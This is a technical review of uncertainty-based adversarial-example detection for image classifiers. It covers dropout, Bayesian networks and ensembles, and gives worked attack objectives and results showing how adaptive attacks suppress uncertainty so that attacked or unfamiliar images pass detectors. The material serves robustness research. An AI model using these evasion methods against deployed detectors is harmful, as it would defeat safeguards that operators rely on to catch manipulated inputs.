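In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested whether dropout passes disagree on perturbed images because those images lie away from natural ones. They assumed that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, called the data manifold, and that a perturbation pushes an image off it. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had argued that training with dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process, and Gaussian processes are statistical models whose uncertainty typically grows away from the data.

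Feinman and colleagues measured the variance across 50 passes before and after five attacks, using only images the network had classified correctly. The table shows how often the variance rose. Its last column gives the AUROC of their full detector, which combines the variance with a second signal.

| Attack | Variance rose, MNIST | Variance rose, CIFAR-10 | Full detector, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
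| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 72.2% |
| Iterative, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Iterative, continued past the boundary | 60.7% | 4.0% | 95.4% |
| Saliency map (changes a few influential pixels) | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner (searches for a minimal change) | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.2% |

The iterative attack is an early form of PGD. In the third row, it kept running for a fixed number of steps after the label had changed, and the variance then rose for only 4.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. The attack did not target the variance, but it pushed the average prediction close to certainty for the wrong class, which left almost no room for predictions to differ between passes. The perturbation was also smaller than FGSM's, with an average Euclidean length of 2.14 against 2.74.

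The full detector still worked on those images because it also uses a density estimate, which measures how closely an image's activity in the last hidden layer resembles that of training images from the predicted class. This estimate fell for 98.8% of them. The overall CIFAR-10 figure of 85.5% therefore reflects both dropout and density. The detector was also a logistic regression trained on examples from the same attacks, which a defender would not have for a new attack.

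The link between dropout and Gaussian processes is now also in doubt. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network on simple problems. The other two models' uncertainty increased away from the data, while dropout's stayed roughly constant.

### How Carlini and Wagner bypassed the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten published detectors, including one that used dropout variance alone. Their version used 30 passes and rejected any input whose variance exceeded a threshold. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, it caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

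The first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an extra class that the perturbed image had to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. Gradient descent could not balance the variance against the rest of the attack, because the variance is computed from probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, while the rest of the attack uses logits, which differ much less.

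They then left the variance out of the attack altogether. They drew K dropout masks (each mask is one choice of units to switch off), which gave K ordinary networks, and looked for a small perturbation that minimises

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Zⱼ is the vector of logits from network j, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and κ is the margin by which t should lead. The loss reaches its minimum when t's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ in every network. If the sum includes enough masks, a mask the attacker hasn't seen will very probably give t as well, and passes that all give the same answer have little variance. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

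The attack did need larger perturbations than on an undefended network. On MNIST, their average Euclidean length rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner describe as close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. If pixel values span a range of 1, a length of 1.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5/255 per value, below the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The comparison is rough because a Euclidean attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels.

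Dropout was nevertheless the most effective of the ten defences, and the only one they considered not completely broken. They attribute the larger perturbations it requires to the attacker not knowing which dropout masks will be used. A perturbation that works for any mask is nearly as general as a black-box attack, which works on a network the attacker has never seen. The MNIST perturbations fooled a separately trained dropout network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when they were made 15% longer.

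### What the random masks cost in computation

The attacker cannot predict the defender's masks but can draw others from the same distribution. Suppose that, for one pixel, the gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the masks. Averaging the gradient over K masks keeps the mean the same but reduces the standard deviation to σ/√K. If μ is half of σ and the noise is normally distributed, the gradient from one mask has the wrong sign 31% of the time, and the average over ten masks has the wrong sign 6% of the time. Many of the remaining errors cancel during a PGD attack because the pixel moves in the right direction far more often than in the wrong one.

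Feng and colleagues drew ten dropout samples per attack step and found no need for more. A 40-step attack on a dropout network then takes 400 passes, each with a gradient computation, compared with 40 for a network without dropout. Their dropout networks used 100 passes for every prediction, so in this comparison dropout increased the attacker's computation tenfold and the defender's a hundredfold.

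An attacker can avoid most of the sampling by computing gradients with dropout switched off. In the ACE results, these gradients often damaged the dropout entropy more than gradients of the entropy itself. An attacker can also directly minimise the variance across dropout passes, and the same method applies to the variance across ensemble members.

### Should the detector use mutual information?

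Smith and Gal thought the choice of score was part of the problem. A detector based on predictive entropy would reject many ambiguous inputs that are not adversarial, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, but mutual information should stay low for them.

They tested the distinction by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produces an unnatural overlay. Blending inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, produces plausible but ambiguous digits. The entropy rose in both cases. The mutual information peaked for the pixel overlays and stayed roughly flat for the plausible digits, as a measure of distance from the manifold should.

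They then moved to photographs of cats and dogs, with a ResNet-50 that had dropout only near its output. The detector had to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones, using 20 passes. These are the AUROCs at a budget of 5 steps on the 255 scale:

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
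| Basic iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Iterative with momentum | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Every AUROC for entropy is below 0.5, so by that measure the network was more confident about attacked images than about the others. Only mutual information tended to be higher for attacked images. An AUROC of 0.048 still separates the two groups, so a detector could flag images with extremely low entropy. But an attacker who knew the rule could stop the attack sooner and leave the entropy at an ordinary level.

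Smith and Gal mapped dropout's uncertainty over the autoencoder's compressed space and found "holes", regions where the reconstructed images were nonsense but the network was still confident. They attributed the holes to the dropout approximation, which captures the plausible weights around one solution but misses other solutions that fit the data equally well. Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starts filled some of the holes.

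They also concluded that dropout makes a network harder to attack, but their cats-and-dogs results suggest otherwise. The basic iterative attack changed the label of 90.0% of images with dropout on and 75.7% with it off. On this data set, averaging the passes also lowered accuracy on unattacked images. They call this a quirk of the model and suspect that a high dropout rate caused it.

### The theoretical case for Bayesian networks

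A Bayesian neural network replaces fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Dropout is a cheap approximation to this. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that in an idealised limit the averaging removes the gradient that an attacker needs. Their argument has three steps:

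1. If a network fits the data perfectly everywhere on the manifold, its loss there is zero, and moving along the manifold does not change it. Any gradient that remains points off the manifold.
2. The data say nothing about the slope in those directions. For every network that fits, an infinitely wide network exists that fits equally well and has the opposite slope.
3. If the posterior gives opposite slopes equal weight, they cancel in the average, even though each network sampled from the posterior is vulnerable on its own.

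The third step needs a proof, because an arbitrary distribution over weights would not balance the slopes. An infinitely wide Bayesian network with normal priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process. The average prediction of a Gaussian process at an input x is a weighted sum of terms K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input xᵢ, where K measures the similarity of two inputs. Suppose that K is a function g of the product x·xᵢ and that the manifold is a flat subspace. In a direction v at right angles to the subspace, the slope of each term is

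g′(x·xᵢ) (v·xᵢ) = 0

because every training input lies in the subspace, which makes v·xᵢ zero. With every term flat in that direction, the average is flat too. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the result to other forms of K and to classification.

A test of this used data that lay along a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope away from the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for the Bayesian networks, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. The test sampled the Bayesian networks' weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that comes closer to the exact posterior than any practical alternative.

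The theorem requires infinite width, the exact posterior and a flat manifold, though Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately on curved ones. It also applies only to points on the manifold. PGD can start from a random point within its perturbation budget, which generally lies off the manifold, where the gradient need not vanish. Even on the manifold, a real network's gradient will be small but not exactly zero. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign could still guide a successful attack, since FGSM uses only the sign.

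Dropout is further from the ideal than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is. All its forward passes share one set of weights with different units removed, so there is little reason to expect opposite slopes to occur equally often.

Their experiments nevertheless looked encouraging. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.1, PGD failed on 86% of images against a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51% against one trained with variational inference (an approximation that needs less compute), and 33% against an ordinary network. A gradient-free attack, which estimates gradients by querying the network instead of computing them directly, was also less effective against the Bayesian networks.

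### The errors behind the favourable results

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind four papers' claims of robustness, including those by Smith and Gal and by Bortolussi and colleagues. They found that the tests were too weak or leaked information to the detector.

Two errors affected the cats-and-dogs detector directly. The first was in how the code used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values. The layer uses the mean and spread of the current batch of images during training, but should use stored values at test time. The code left the layer in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so the batch statistics could reveal which group an image came from.

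The second error corrupted the noisy images. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to the range from 0 to 1, so almost every value became 0 or 1. The images all looked alike, and their mutual information was very small. Because the test counted noisy images as harmless, their low scores made the detector look better than it was.

All the code that Feng and colleagues examined also applied the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities. If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 100%, the second softmax lowers it to 23% and raises each of the others to 8.5%. The loss then responds weakly to changes in the input, which weakens the attack. With only two classes, however, the second softmax changes the sign of the gradient only through rounding, so the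 other two errors probably did more to make the cats-and-dogs result look better than it was.

A different mistake affected the tests of the Bayesian theory. The attacks averaged the gradients of the separate losses, when they should have used the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. With two classes, the difference is easy to write down. Let pₘ be the probability of the true class in pass m, and zₘ the lead of its logit over the other one. The two attacks follow, respectively,

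−(1/M) Σₘ (1 − pₘ) ∇zₘ  and  −Σₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ) ∇zₘ / Σₘ pₘ

If two passes have pₘ = 0.6 and pₘ = 0.01, the second already misclassifies the input. Averaging the gradients gives the passes relative weights of 0.40 and 0.99, so most of the step pushes the second pass further toward the wrong answer. In the correct gradient, the weights are 0.24 and 0.01, so nearly all of the step acts on the first pass, which is still correct.

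Some of these networks also produced logits so large that the computed gradient was exactly zero for many images. An attack without a gradient has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while building the perturbations, then tested the perturbed images on the unmodified network. The table gives the accuracy on attacked MNIST images, with a budget of 0.3 in the corrected tests:

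| Training method | FGSM, published | FGSM, corrected | PGD, published | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The theorem still holds, and Feng and colleagues do not dispute it. They also tried smaller budgets in their own experiments and found no significant difference in accuracy between Bayesian and ordinary networks, so the large budget does not explain the collapse.

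The fourth paper, by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its attack took the gradient from a single randomly chosen network and used PGD steps thousands of times larger than the budget, so each step pushed the perturbation to the edge of the permitted range. With a budget of 0.16, correcting the attack cut accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%.

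After the errors in the cats-and-dogs code were fixed, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest. Mutual information did no better than total uncertainty. A longer attack made the detector reject clean images before attacked ones. The strongest version first made the network misclassify images with dropout off, then took 40 steps to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. It cut accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector.

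### Results under PGD and PGD+

Feng and colleagues then trained and attacked their own networks. Their attack, PGD+, first targets the label and then the predictive entropy. It uses the network's own prediction as the correct answer, so unlike ACE it doesn't need true labels. They found it stronger than an 80-step attack on the label alone or an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals.

The table gives average selective accuracy, in per cent, on test sets that are half clean and half attacked. Random rejection gives 50, and the nominal floor is 12.5.

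| Data and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, variational inference | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |

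Dropout helps against FGSM on CIFAR-10, but less than its score of 77.0 suggests. The network correctly classifies 94.1% of the clean images and 26.5% of the FGSM images, so random rejection would score about 60. Under PGD, it correctly classifies only 4.2% of the attacked images, so random rejection would score 49. Dropout scores far lower, at 22.9. An operator who rejected the most uncertain images there would discard mainly clean ones and keep the attacked ones.

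Almost all of this damage comes from the ordinary label attack. The second stage of PGD+ lowers the CIFAR-10 score by only three more points, and on MNIST it makes the attack on dropout slightly weaker. This result seems to contradict the 95% detection rate that Carlini and Wagner measured on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who ignored the detector. Their attack looked for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where different dropout masks give different predictions. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget and moves the image well past the boundary. Feinman and colleagues had found the same contrast between two versions of an iterative attack, with variance rising for 83.4% of images in one and 4.0% in the other.

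OOD detection failed even more completely. The test set was half CIFAR-10 images and half photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and the attack lowered the entropy of the house numbers only. Dropout's average selective accuracy fell from 77.5% to 75.3% under FGSM and to 15.3% under PGD. The lowest possible score is about 15%, so under PGD the network rejected practically every CIFAR-10 image before any house number. Testing with FGSM alone would have revealed almost no problem.

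Hamiltonian Monte Carlo held up better than dropout. On MNIST, its uncertainty was still somewhat informative under attack, with an above-random score of 60.2 under PGD+, even though PGD cut its accuracy on attacked images to 0.6%. This gives some support to Smith and Gal, who attributed dropout's failures to its crude approximation and expected better approximations to help. But the advantage was limited. The score fell below random on Fashion-MNIST (a set of small clothing pictures), and in OOD detection on MNIST it was 47.2 under PGD, compared with 20.0 for dropout. The networks had only about 100,000 weights because the method is too slow for larger ones, and nobody has shown that the advantage persists at a practical size.

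### Recent reports of rising uncertainty

Papers from 2025 still report that dropout uncertainty rises under attack. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets in simulated images, and ran 100 passes per image. For one example image, the variance rose from 0.222 to 5.614 under PGD with a budget of 0.03, but reached at most 0.555 under FGSM.

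Neither attack was adaptive, and the PGD figure may not show disagreement between passes. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, and the reported values must come from logits or some rescaled quantity. If they are logits, a variance of 5.6 means that passes typically differ by about 2.4. If the wrong class leads by 20, a difference that small hardly matters, and every pass still gives that class nearly all the probability. PGD tends to enlarge the logits, and because the network applies dropout just before its last layer, larger contributions to a logit also increase its variance. Lekhak and colleagues caution that the trend might not hold for other attacks.

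Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, report that FGSM, PGD and a basic iterative attack sharply raise the dropout uncertainty of a classifier of celebrity photographs, but they give no uncertainty values. All three attacks try to change the predicted label, not to keep uncertainty low. The paper recommends using the uncertainty score to flag suspicious inputs after deployment, but its evidence does not show that this would work against an attacker who knows about the score.

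*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) tested dropout on data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A model trained only on normal data became much more uncertain when the researchers added false points. But they spread the points uniformly over the ground plane and did not optimise them to keep the uncertainty low. The result shows that dropout can detect crude spoofing, so it is useful against an attacker with little control over the sensor.

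None of the three evaluations tested an attack on the uncertainty score itself. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested such an attack on networks trained by variational inference and found that it could nearly erase the difference in entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images.

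## Do ensemble members still disagree under attack?

Ensemble members hardly disagree when the attacker knows every member. Ledda and colleagues attacked five-member ensembles with perturbations of the size usually allowed on CIFAR-10 and cut the variance across members to about 10⁻⁶, so the members' probabilities typically differed by around 0.001. Training the members to differ makes simple attacks less effective, but stronger attacks have overcome the best-known method for doing this.

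### One perturbation for every member

The attacker can add only one perturbation to an image, and every ensemble member receives it, so it has to push all the members towards the same answer. Unlike dropout masks, the members are fixed, so a white-box attacker can compute each member's gradient exactly and sum the gradients. Each extra member adds one gradient computation per step for the attacker, while the defender has to train that member in full and run it on every input.

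Extra members also make each step less efficient, because their gradients partly cancel. Suppose the gradients at each pixel are normally distributed with equal variance, and any two members' gradients have correlation ρ. A signed step along the sum of the M gradients then moves each member, on average, by the fraction

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

of the distance that the same budget would achieve against that member alone. With five members and unrelated gradients (ρ = 0), the fraction is 45%, so the attacker needs about 2.2 times the budget. With ρ = 0.2, it is 60%, and even an infinitely large ensemble would only force the attacker to use 2.2 times the budget.

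The ACE results at the smallest budget, 0.00005, are close to the formula for unrelated gradients. Galil and El-Yaniv found that AURC × 1,000 rose by 16.2 for one ResNet50, 9.1 for an ensemble of three, 7.4 for five and 5.8 for ten. The ensembles' increases are 56%, 46% and 36% of the single network's, compared with 58%, 45% and 32% from the formula. This comparison is rough because AURC also depends on how the clean scores are spread.

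The gradients can't be completely unrelated, though, because perturbations computed on other ResNet50s also work on one the attacker has never seen. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, attribute such transfer to similarity between the networks. Members trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar features, because nothing in their training makes them differ. If two networks rely on the same faint pattern in the pixels, changing that pattern fools both. When Pang and colleagues plotted the final hidden features of three separately trained networks, the plots looked alike.

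Adversarial examples made for one network don't always fool another. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that networks trained from different random starts can have very different internal representations, even with the same architecture. Transferred attacks often need much larger perturbations than white-box ones, and the best typically succeed less than half the time. This protects an ensemble only if the attacker lacks access to its members, because an attacker with every member's gradients doesn't need to rely on transfer.

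Disagreement under attack also depends on how the ensemble combines its members. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that an attacker can change an average of logits by making one member's logits extreme. Suppose that, with two classes, four of five members score the correct class 5 logits higher than the wrong one. If the attacker makes the fifth score the wrong class 30 logits higher, the average puts the wrong class ahead by 2, which is a confidence of 0.88. The members' own probabilities still differ sharply, with a mutual information of about 0.48 nats out of a possible 0.69, so a disagreement score would reveal the attack. Deep ensembles normally average probabilities instead, which limits the influence of each of the M members to 1/M. The attacker then has to change most of the members' predictions, which removes much of the disagreement.

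### Three ways to remove the disagreement

Ledda and colleagues compared three overconfidence attacks, each of which uses PGD to minimise a different quantity. In the notation used earlier, with pₘ for the output of member or pass m and p̄ for the average, these are:

- **Minimum-variance attack:** (1/M) Σₘ ‖pₘ‖² − ‖p̄‖², the variance across outputs.
- **Auto-target attack:** −ln p̄_c, where c is the most likely wrong class.
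- **Stabilizing attack:** −ln p̄_c, where c is the most likely class, right or wrong.

The stabilizing attack never computes the variance but still reduces it, because the outputs can't differ much when the average probability p̄_c of one class is close to 1. The total variance across classes is at most 1 − p̄_c², which is about 0.002 when p̄_c is 0.999.

The minimum-variance attack constrains the outputs less, since it only reduces their disagreement, and they can agree on an unconfident answer. Its gradient also shrinks as the outputs converge. Ledda and colleagues minimised the logarithm of the variance and report that this worked better. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the sign of any gradient, so with signed steps the benefit presumably came from better numerical precision.

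The auto-target attack, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, must move the outputs further because it has to change the label first. Uncertainty rises while the outputs cross the decision boundary and falls once they settle on the wrong class. An attacker who keeps the first misclassified image therefore gets one with high uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty fell consistently when they instead kept the image with the lowest uncertainty at each step.

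The experiments used ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks had budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and each ran for 150 steps of 0.002, about half of 1/255. The ensembles had five members. The dropout networks had dropout after every convolutional and linear layer. Some used it in both training and prediction, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and others used it only in prediction. The attacks on dropout networks used 30 forward passes per step, and the evaluation used 100.

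The stabilizing attack was generally the most effective at lowering both variance and entropy. Neither it nor the minimum-variance attack reduced accuracy, so the operator would see the same predictions with less reported uncertainty. At 8/255, all three attacks reduced the ensembles' variance to about 10⁻⁶. Networks trained with dropout started with similar variance, but theirs fell only to about 10⁻⁴. When dropout was added only at prediction time, variance started higher and was harder to reduce to zero.

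Both values are very small despite the hundredfold difference between them. They correspond to typical differences between outputs of 0.001 and 0.01. Ledda and colleagues cite earlier work on dropout in which a detector used a variance threshold of 0.02. If that detector measures variance on a similar scale, both values are far below its threshold, and the attacked images would pass in either case.

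### Unfamiliar images that look familiar

The attacks also change how images rank by uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues showed this with the mixed test described earlier, which pools 600 CIFAR-10 and 900 CIFAR-100 images and rejects the most uncertain first. They perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images, whose classes the networks had never seen.

CIFAR-100 images make up 60% of the set, and no answer on them can be correct, so accuracy on the full set is at most 40%. A perfect uncertainty score would remove all of these images first, leaving only CIFAR-10 images. A completely inverted score would remove the CIFAR-10 images first, and accuracy would fall to zero once 40% of the set was removed.

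On clean images, all the methods detected unfamiliar inputs adequately. As the allowed perturbation grew, the methods began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. At 8/255, the stabilizing attack completely defeated the ensembles and the networks with dropout added at prediction time. Networks trained with dropout were somewhat more robust, especially against the minimum-variance attack. Ledda and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested and dropout tended to be the most robust. They suggest that more than five members might help, but didn't test this.

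They also attacked Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which needs only one forward pass. DUQ learns a centre for each class in the network's feature space. It predicts the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. An attacker can therefore lower the uncertainty by moving an image's features towards the nearest centre. Moving them towards the centre of a wrong class both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker faces no trade-off.

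Even small perturbations damaged DUQ's ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but accuracy in the mixed test did not fall to zero at larger budgets. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images start too far from any centre to get very close to one. The attack's settings may also be part of the reason, because its ten steps of 0.001 could move a pixel by at most about 2.6/255 from its starting point. Unless the attack started from a random point, it could not use most of an 8/255 budget.

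The last test was on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. With a budget of 2/255 and dropout added at prediction time, the minimum-variance attack lowered the overall variance but left uncertainty high along the edges of objects, where neighbouring pixels belong to different classes. Ledda and colleagues avoided this by pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, which lowered both variance and entropy across the whole image. This also erased the objects from the prediction, whereas the attack on CIFAR-10 had left predictions intact.

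### Why two studies rank ensembles differently

The ACE study found ensembles more resilient than a single network and, at the smaller budgets, dropout only slightly more so. Ledda and colleagues put ensembles last and dropout first. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Galil and El-Yaniv | Ledda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
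| Attack steps | 1 | 150 |
| White-box budget on the 255 scale | 0.013 to 1.3 | 1 to 8 |
| Ensemble score | average softmax confidence | variance and entropy |
| Direction of attack | confidence down if right, up if wrong | uncertainty down |
| Measure | AURC | average uncertainty, and accuracy after rejection |
| Ensemble compared with | one network, and indirectly dropout | dropout and DUQ |

Differences in attack budget explain much of the disagreement about ensembles. In the ACE results, ensembles had a large advantage over a single network at a budget of 0.0005 and almost none at 0.005. Ledda and colleagues' smallest budget was 1/255, or about 0.004, so their tests begin roughly where the advantage ends. At 0.005, ensembles were also not clearly better than dropout in the ACE results. The AURC reached 94% of its worst possible value for an ensemble of five ResNet50s, 97% for MobileNetV2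 with dropout and 81% for VGG16 with dropout. These figures do not establish a ranking because the architectures differ.

Attacks with many steps probably hurt ensembles too. A single step uses the members' gradients at one point, where they may partly cancel. An attack with many steps can fool the easy members first and then concentrate on the rest. Tramèr and colleagues saw an effect of this kind in an ensemble trained for diversity (described below). Its accuracy fell from 20% to 10% when they raised the number of steps from 50 to 250, but they measured only accuracy in that experiment, not uncertainty. Dropout also does much worse under PGD than under FGSM, so the number of steps does not by itself explain why dropout would outperform ensembles.

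The difference between absolute variance and ranking quality explains only part of the conflict. A lower average variance can leave the AURC unchanged, so the ensemble's 10⁻⁶ against dropout's 10⁻⁴ is not evidence that ensembles rank their predictions worse. But Ledda and colleagues also found dropout more robust in the mixed test, which does measure ranking. The absolute level matters in that test because attacked images are ranked alongside clean ones. If many clean CIFAR-10 images have a variance between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, an attacked image at 10⁻⁶ ranks below them and one at 10⁻⁴ ranks above them. Ledda and colleagues do not report the distribution of clean-image variances that would confirm this.

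Dropout most plausibly did better because Ledda and colleagues optimised each perturbation against one sample of dropout masks and evaluated it on another. For the ensemble, they used the same five networks for both steps, so the perturbation could fit those networks exactly. A few outlying passes are enough to produce the remaining dropout variance. If one pass in a hundred differs from the others by 0.1 for a given class, the variance for that class is already about 10⁻⁴.

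The ACE study comes closest to testing this idea. At a budget of 0.005, the attack did much less damage to five ResNet50s when it used the gradients of other ResNet50s instead of their own. A direct test would be to train five new networks, run the attacked images through them and measure the variance again. However, a deployed ensemble keeps the same members for every prediction, so dropout would have an advantage against an attacker who has to choose one perturbation in advance.

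The placement of dropout probably matters too. Ledda and colleagues placed it after every layer, while Galil and El-Yaniv used the standard PyTorch versions of MobileNetV2 and VGG16, which have it only near the output. Masks near the output change the final decision but not most of the network's features. Dropout throughout the network gives the attacker more varied targets, which would help explain why it resisted attack better on CIFAR-10.

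There is good evidence that ensembles beat a single network at very small perturbation budgets. Weaker evidence, from one study of small images whose results were reported as preliminary, suggests that dropout beats ensembles at larger budgets, though both scores were close to useless by 8/255.

### Training the members to differ

If similar features make members easy to attack together, making them less similar should help, but the obvious ways to do this tend to reduce accuracy. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, the ensemble performed worse.

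Pang and colleagues avoid much of this cost by leaving the members free to agree on the right class and making them differ only on the wrong ones. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains all the members together to minimise

Σₘ L(pₘ, y) − α H(p̄) − β ln D

L is the usual cross-entropy loss, H(p̄) is the predictive entropy, and α and β are weights. To compute D, the method removes the true class from each member's probability vector, scales the remaining vector to length 1, and takes the squared volume that the members' vectors span. D is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. In the ideal solution with three members and ten classes, each member spreads its leftover probability over three wrong classes that no other member uses.

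On CIFAR-10, ADP raised the error rates of the three individual networks from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, but lowered the ensemble's from 6.8% to 6.6%. With a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), accuracy under PGD rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-100 it rose less, from 11.7% to 18.3%. Perturbations made for one member also transferred less well to the others.

The training changes what the uncertainty scores mean. At the ideal solution, the mutual information on a correctly classified training image is (1 − q) ln M, where q is the probability of the true class. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Pang and colleagues (α = 2, three members), their equation gives a q of about 0.59, so the mutual information is 0.45 nats. This is higher than in the earlier example where one of three members contradicted the other two. Real networks only approximate this solution, but a threshold chosen for an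 ordinary ensemble would reject many correct predictions from an ensemble trained this way.

Pang and colleagues also used D to detect attacked images and found it effective against standard attacks with large perturbations. None of those attacks tried to control D, so the result does not show that the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

The improvement in accuracy disappeared under stronger attacks. Pang and colleagues had run PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could change by the full budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released networks at the same budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from three random starts cut it to 7%. A different attack, which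 starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, cut accuracy to zero after a few repeats.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) takes a more direct approach. According to *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021), its method reduces the overlap between the sets of perturbations that fool different members, which means lowering ρ in the formula above. The lowest ρ that all pairs of members can share is −1/(M − 1), or −0.25 for five members, where the gradients cancel and a signed step has no direction. To protect against PGD, the gradients would have to cancel throughout the perturbation budget, because the attack can start from a random point and weight the members unequally.

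Tramèr and colleagues broke two other kinds of varied ensemble. In one, each member learned a different grouping of the classes into two sets, and the combined outputs formed a code word for the predicted class. Their attack cut its accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the published 57% to below 5%. In the other, the members used different numerical precisions and the ensemble predicted by majority vote. PGD on the members' average probabilities cut accuracy to 1.5%. Neither test measured disagreement, and a majority can be wrong without being unanimous. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the code-word ensemble would be more robust if it accepted a prediction only when every member agreed.

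### Defences that depend on agreement

An earlier ensemble, from Abbasi and Gagné's *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017), used disagreement as its warning signal. It combined one network trained on all the classes with specialists trained on subsets of them, chosen according to which classes FGSM tends to confuse. With K classes, each class has K relevant specialists, so a unanimous vote for it takes K + 1 votes, including the one from the network trained on all the classes. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble has 21 networks and a unanimous vote takes 11. If the vote isn't unanimous, the system gives a low-confidence answer, which it can reject.

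He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built perturbations that made all the relevant members agree on the wrong class. To do this, the attacker only had to add agreement to the attack's objective. Confidence was then high, so it no longer gave any warning of the attack.

He and colleagues also defeated feature squeezing, which compares one network's outputs on different versions of an image instead of comparing different networks. It runs the network on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. On CIFAR-10, fooling the network on the copy with fewer colours required perturbations with an average Euclidean length of 0.945, compared with 0.214 for the undefended network. With smoothing alone the figure was 0.205, so smoothing gave no protection. The combined detector was not much harder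 to fool than the colour reduction by itself. An ensemble of three unrelated detectors also required barely more distortion than its strongest member.

### Disagreement between layers

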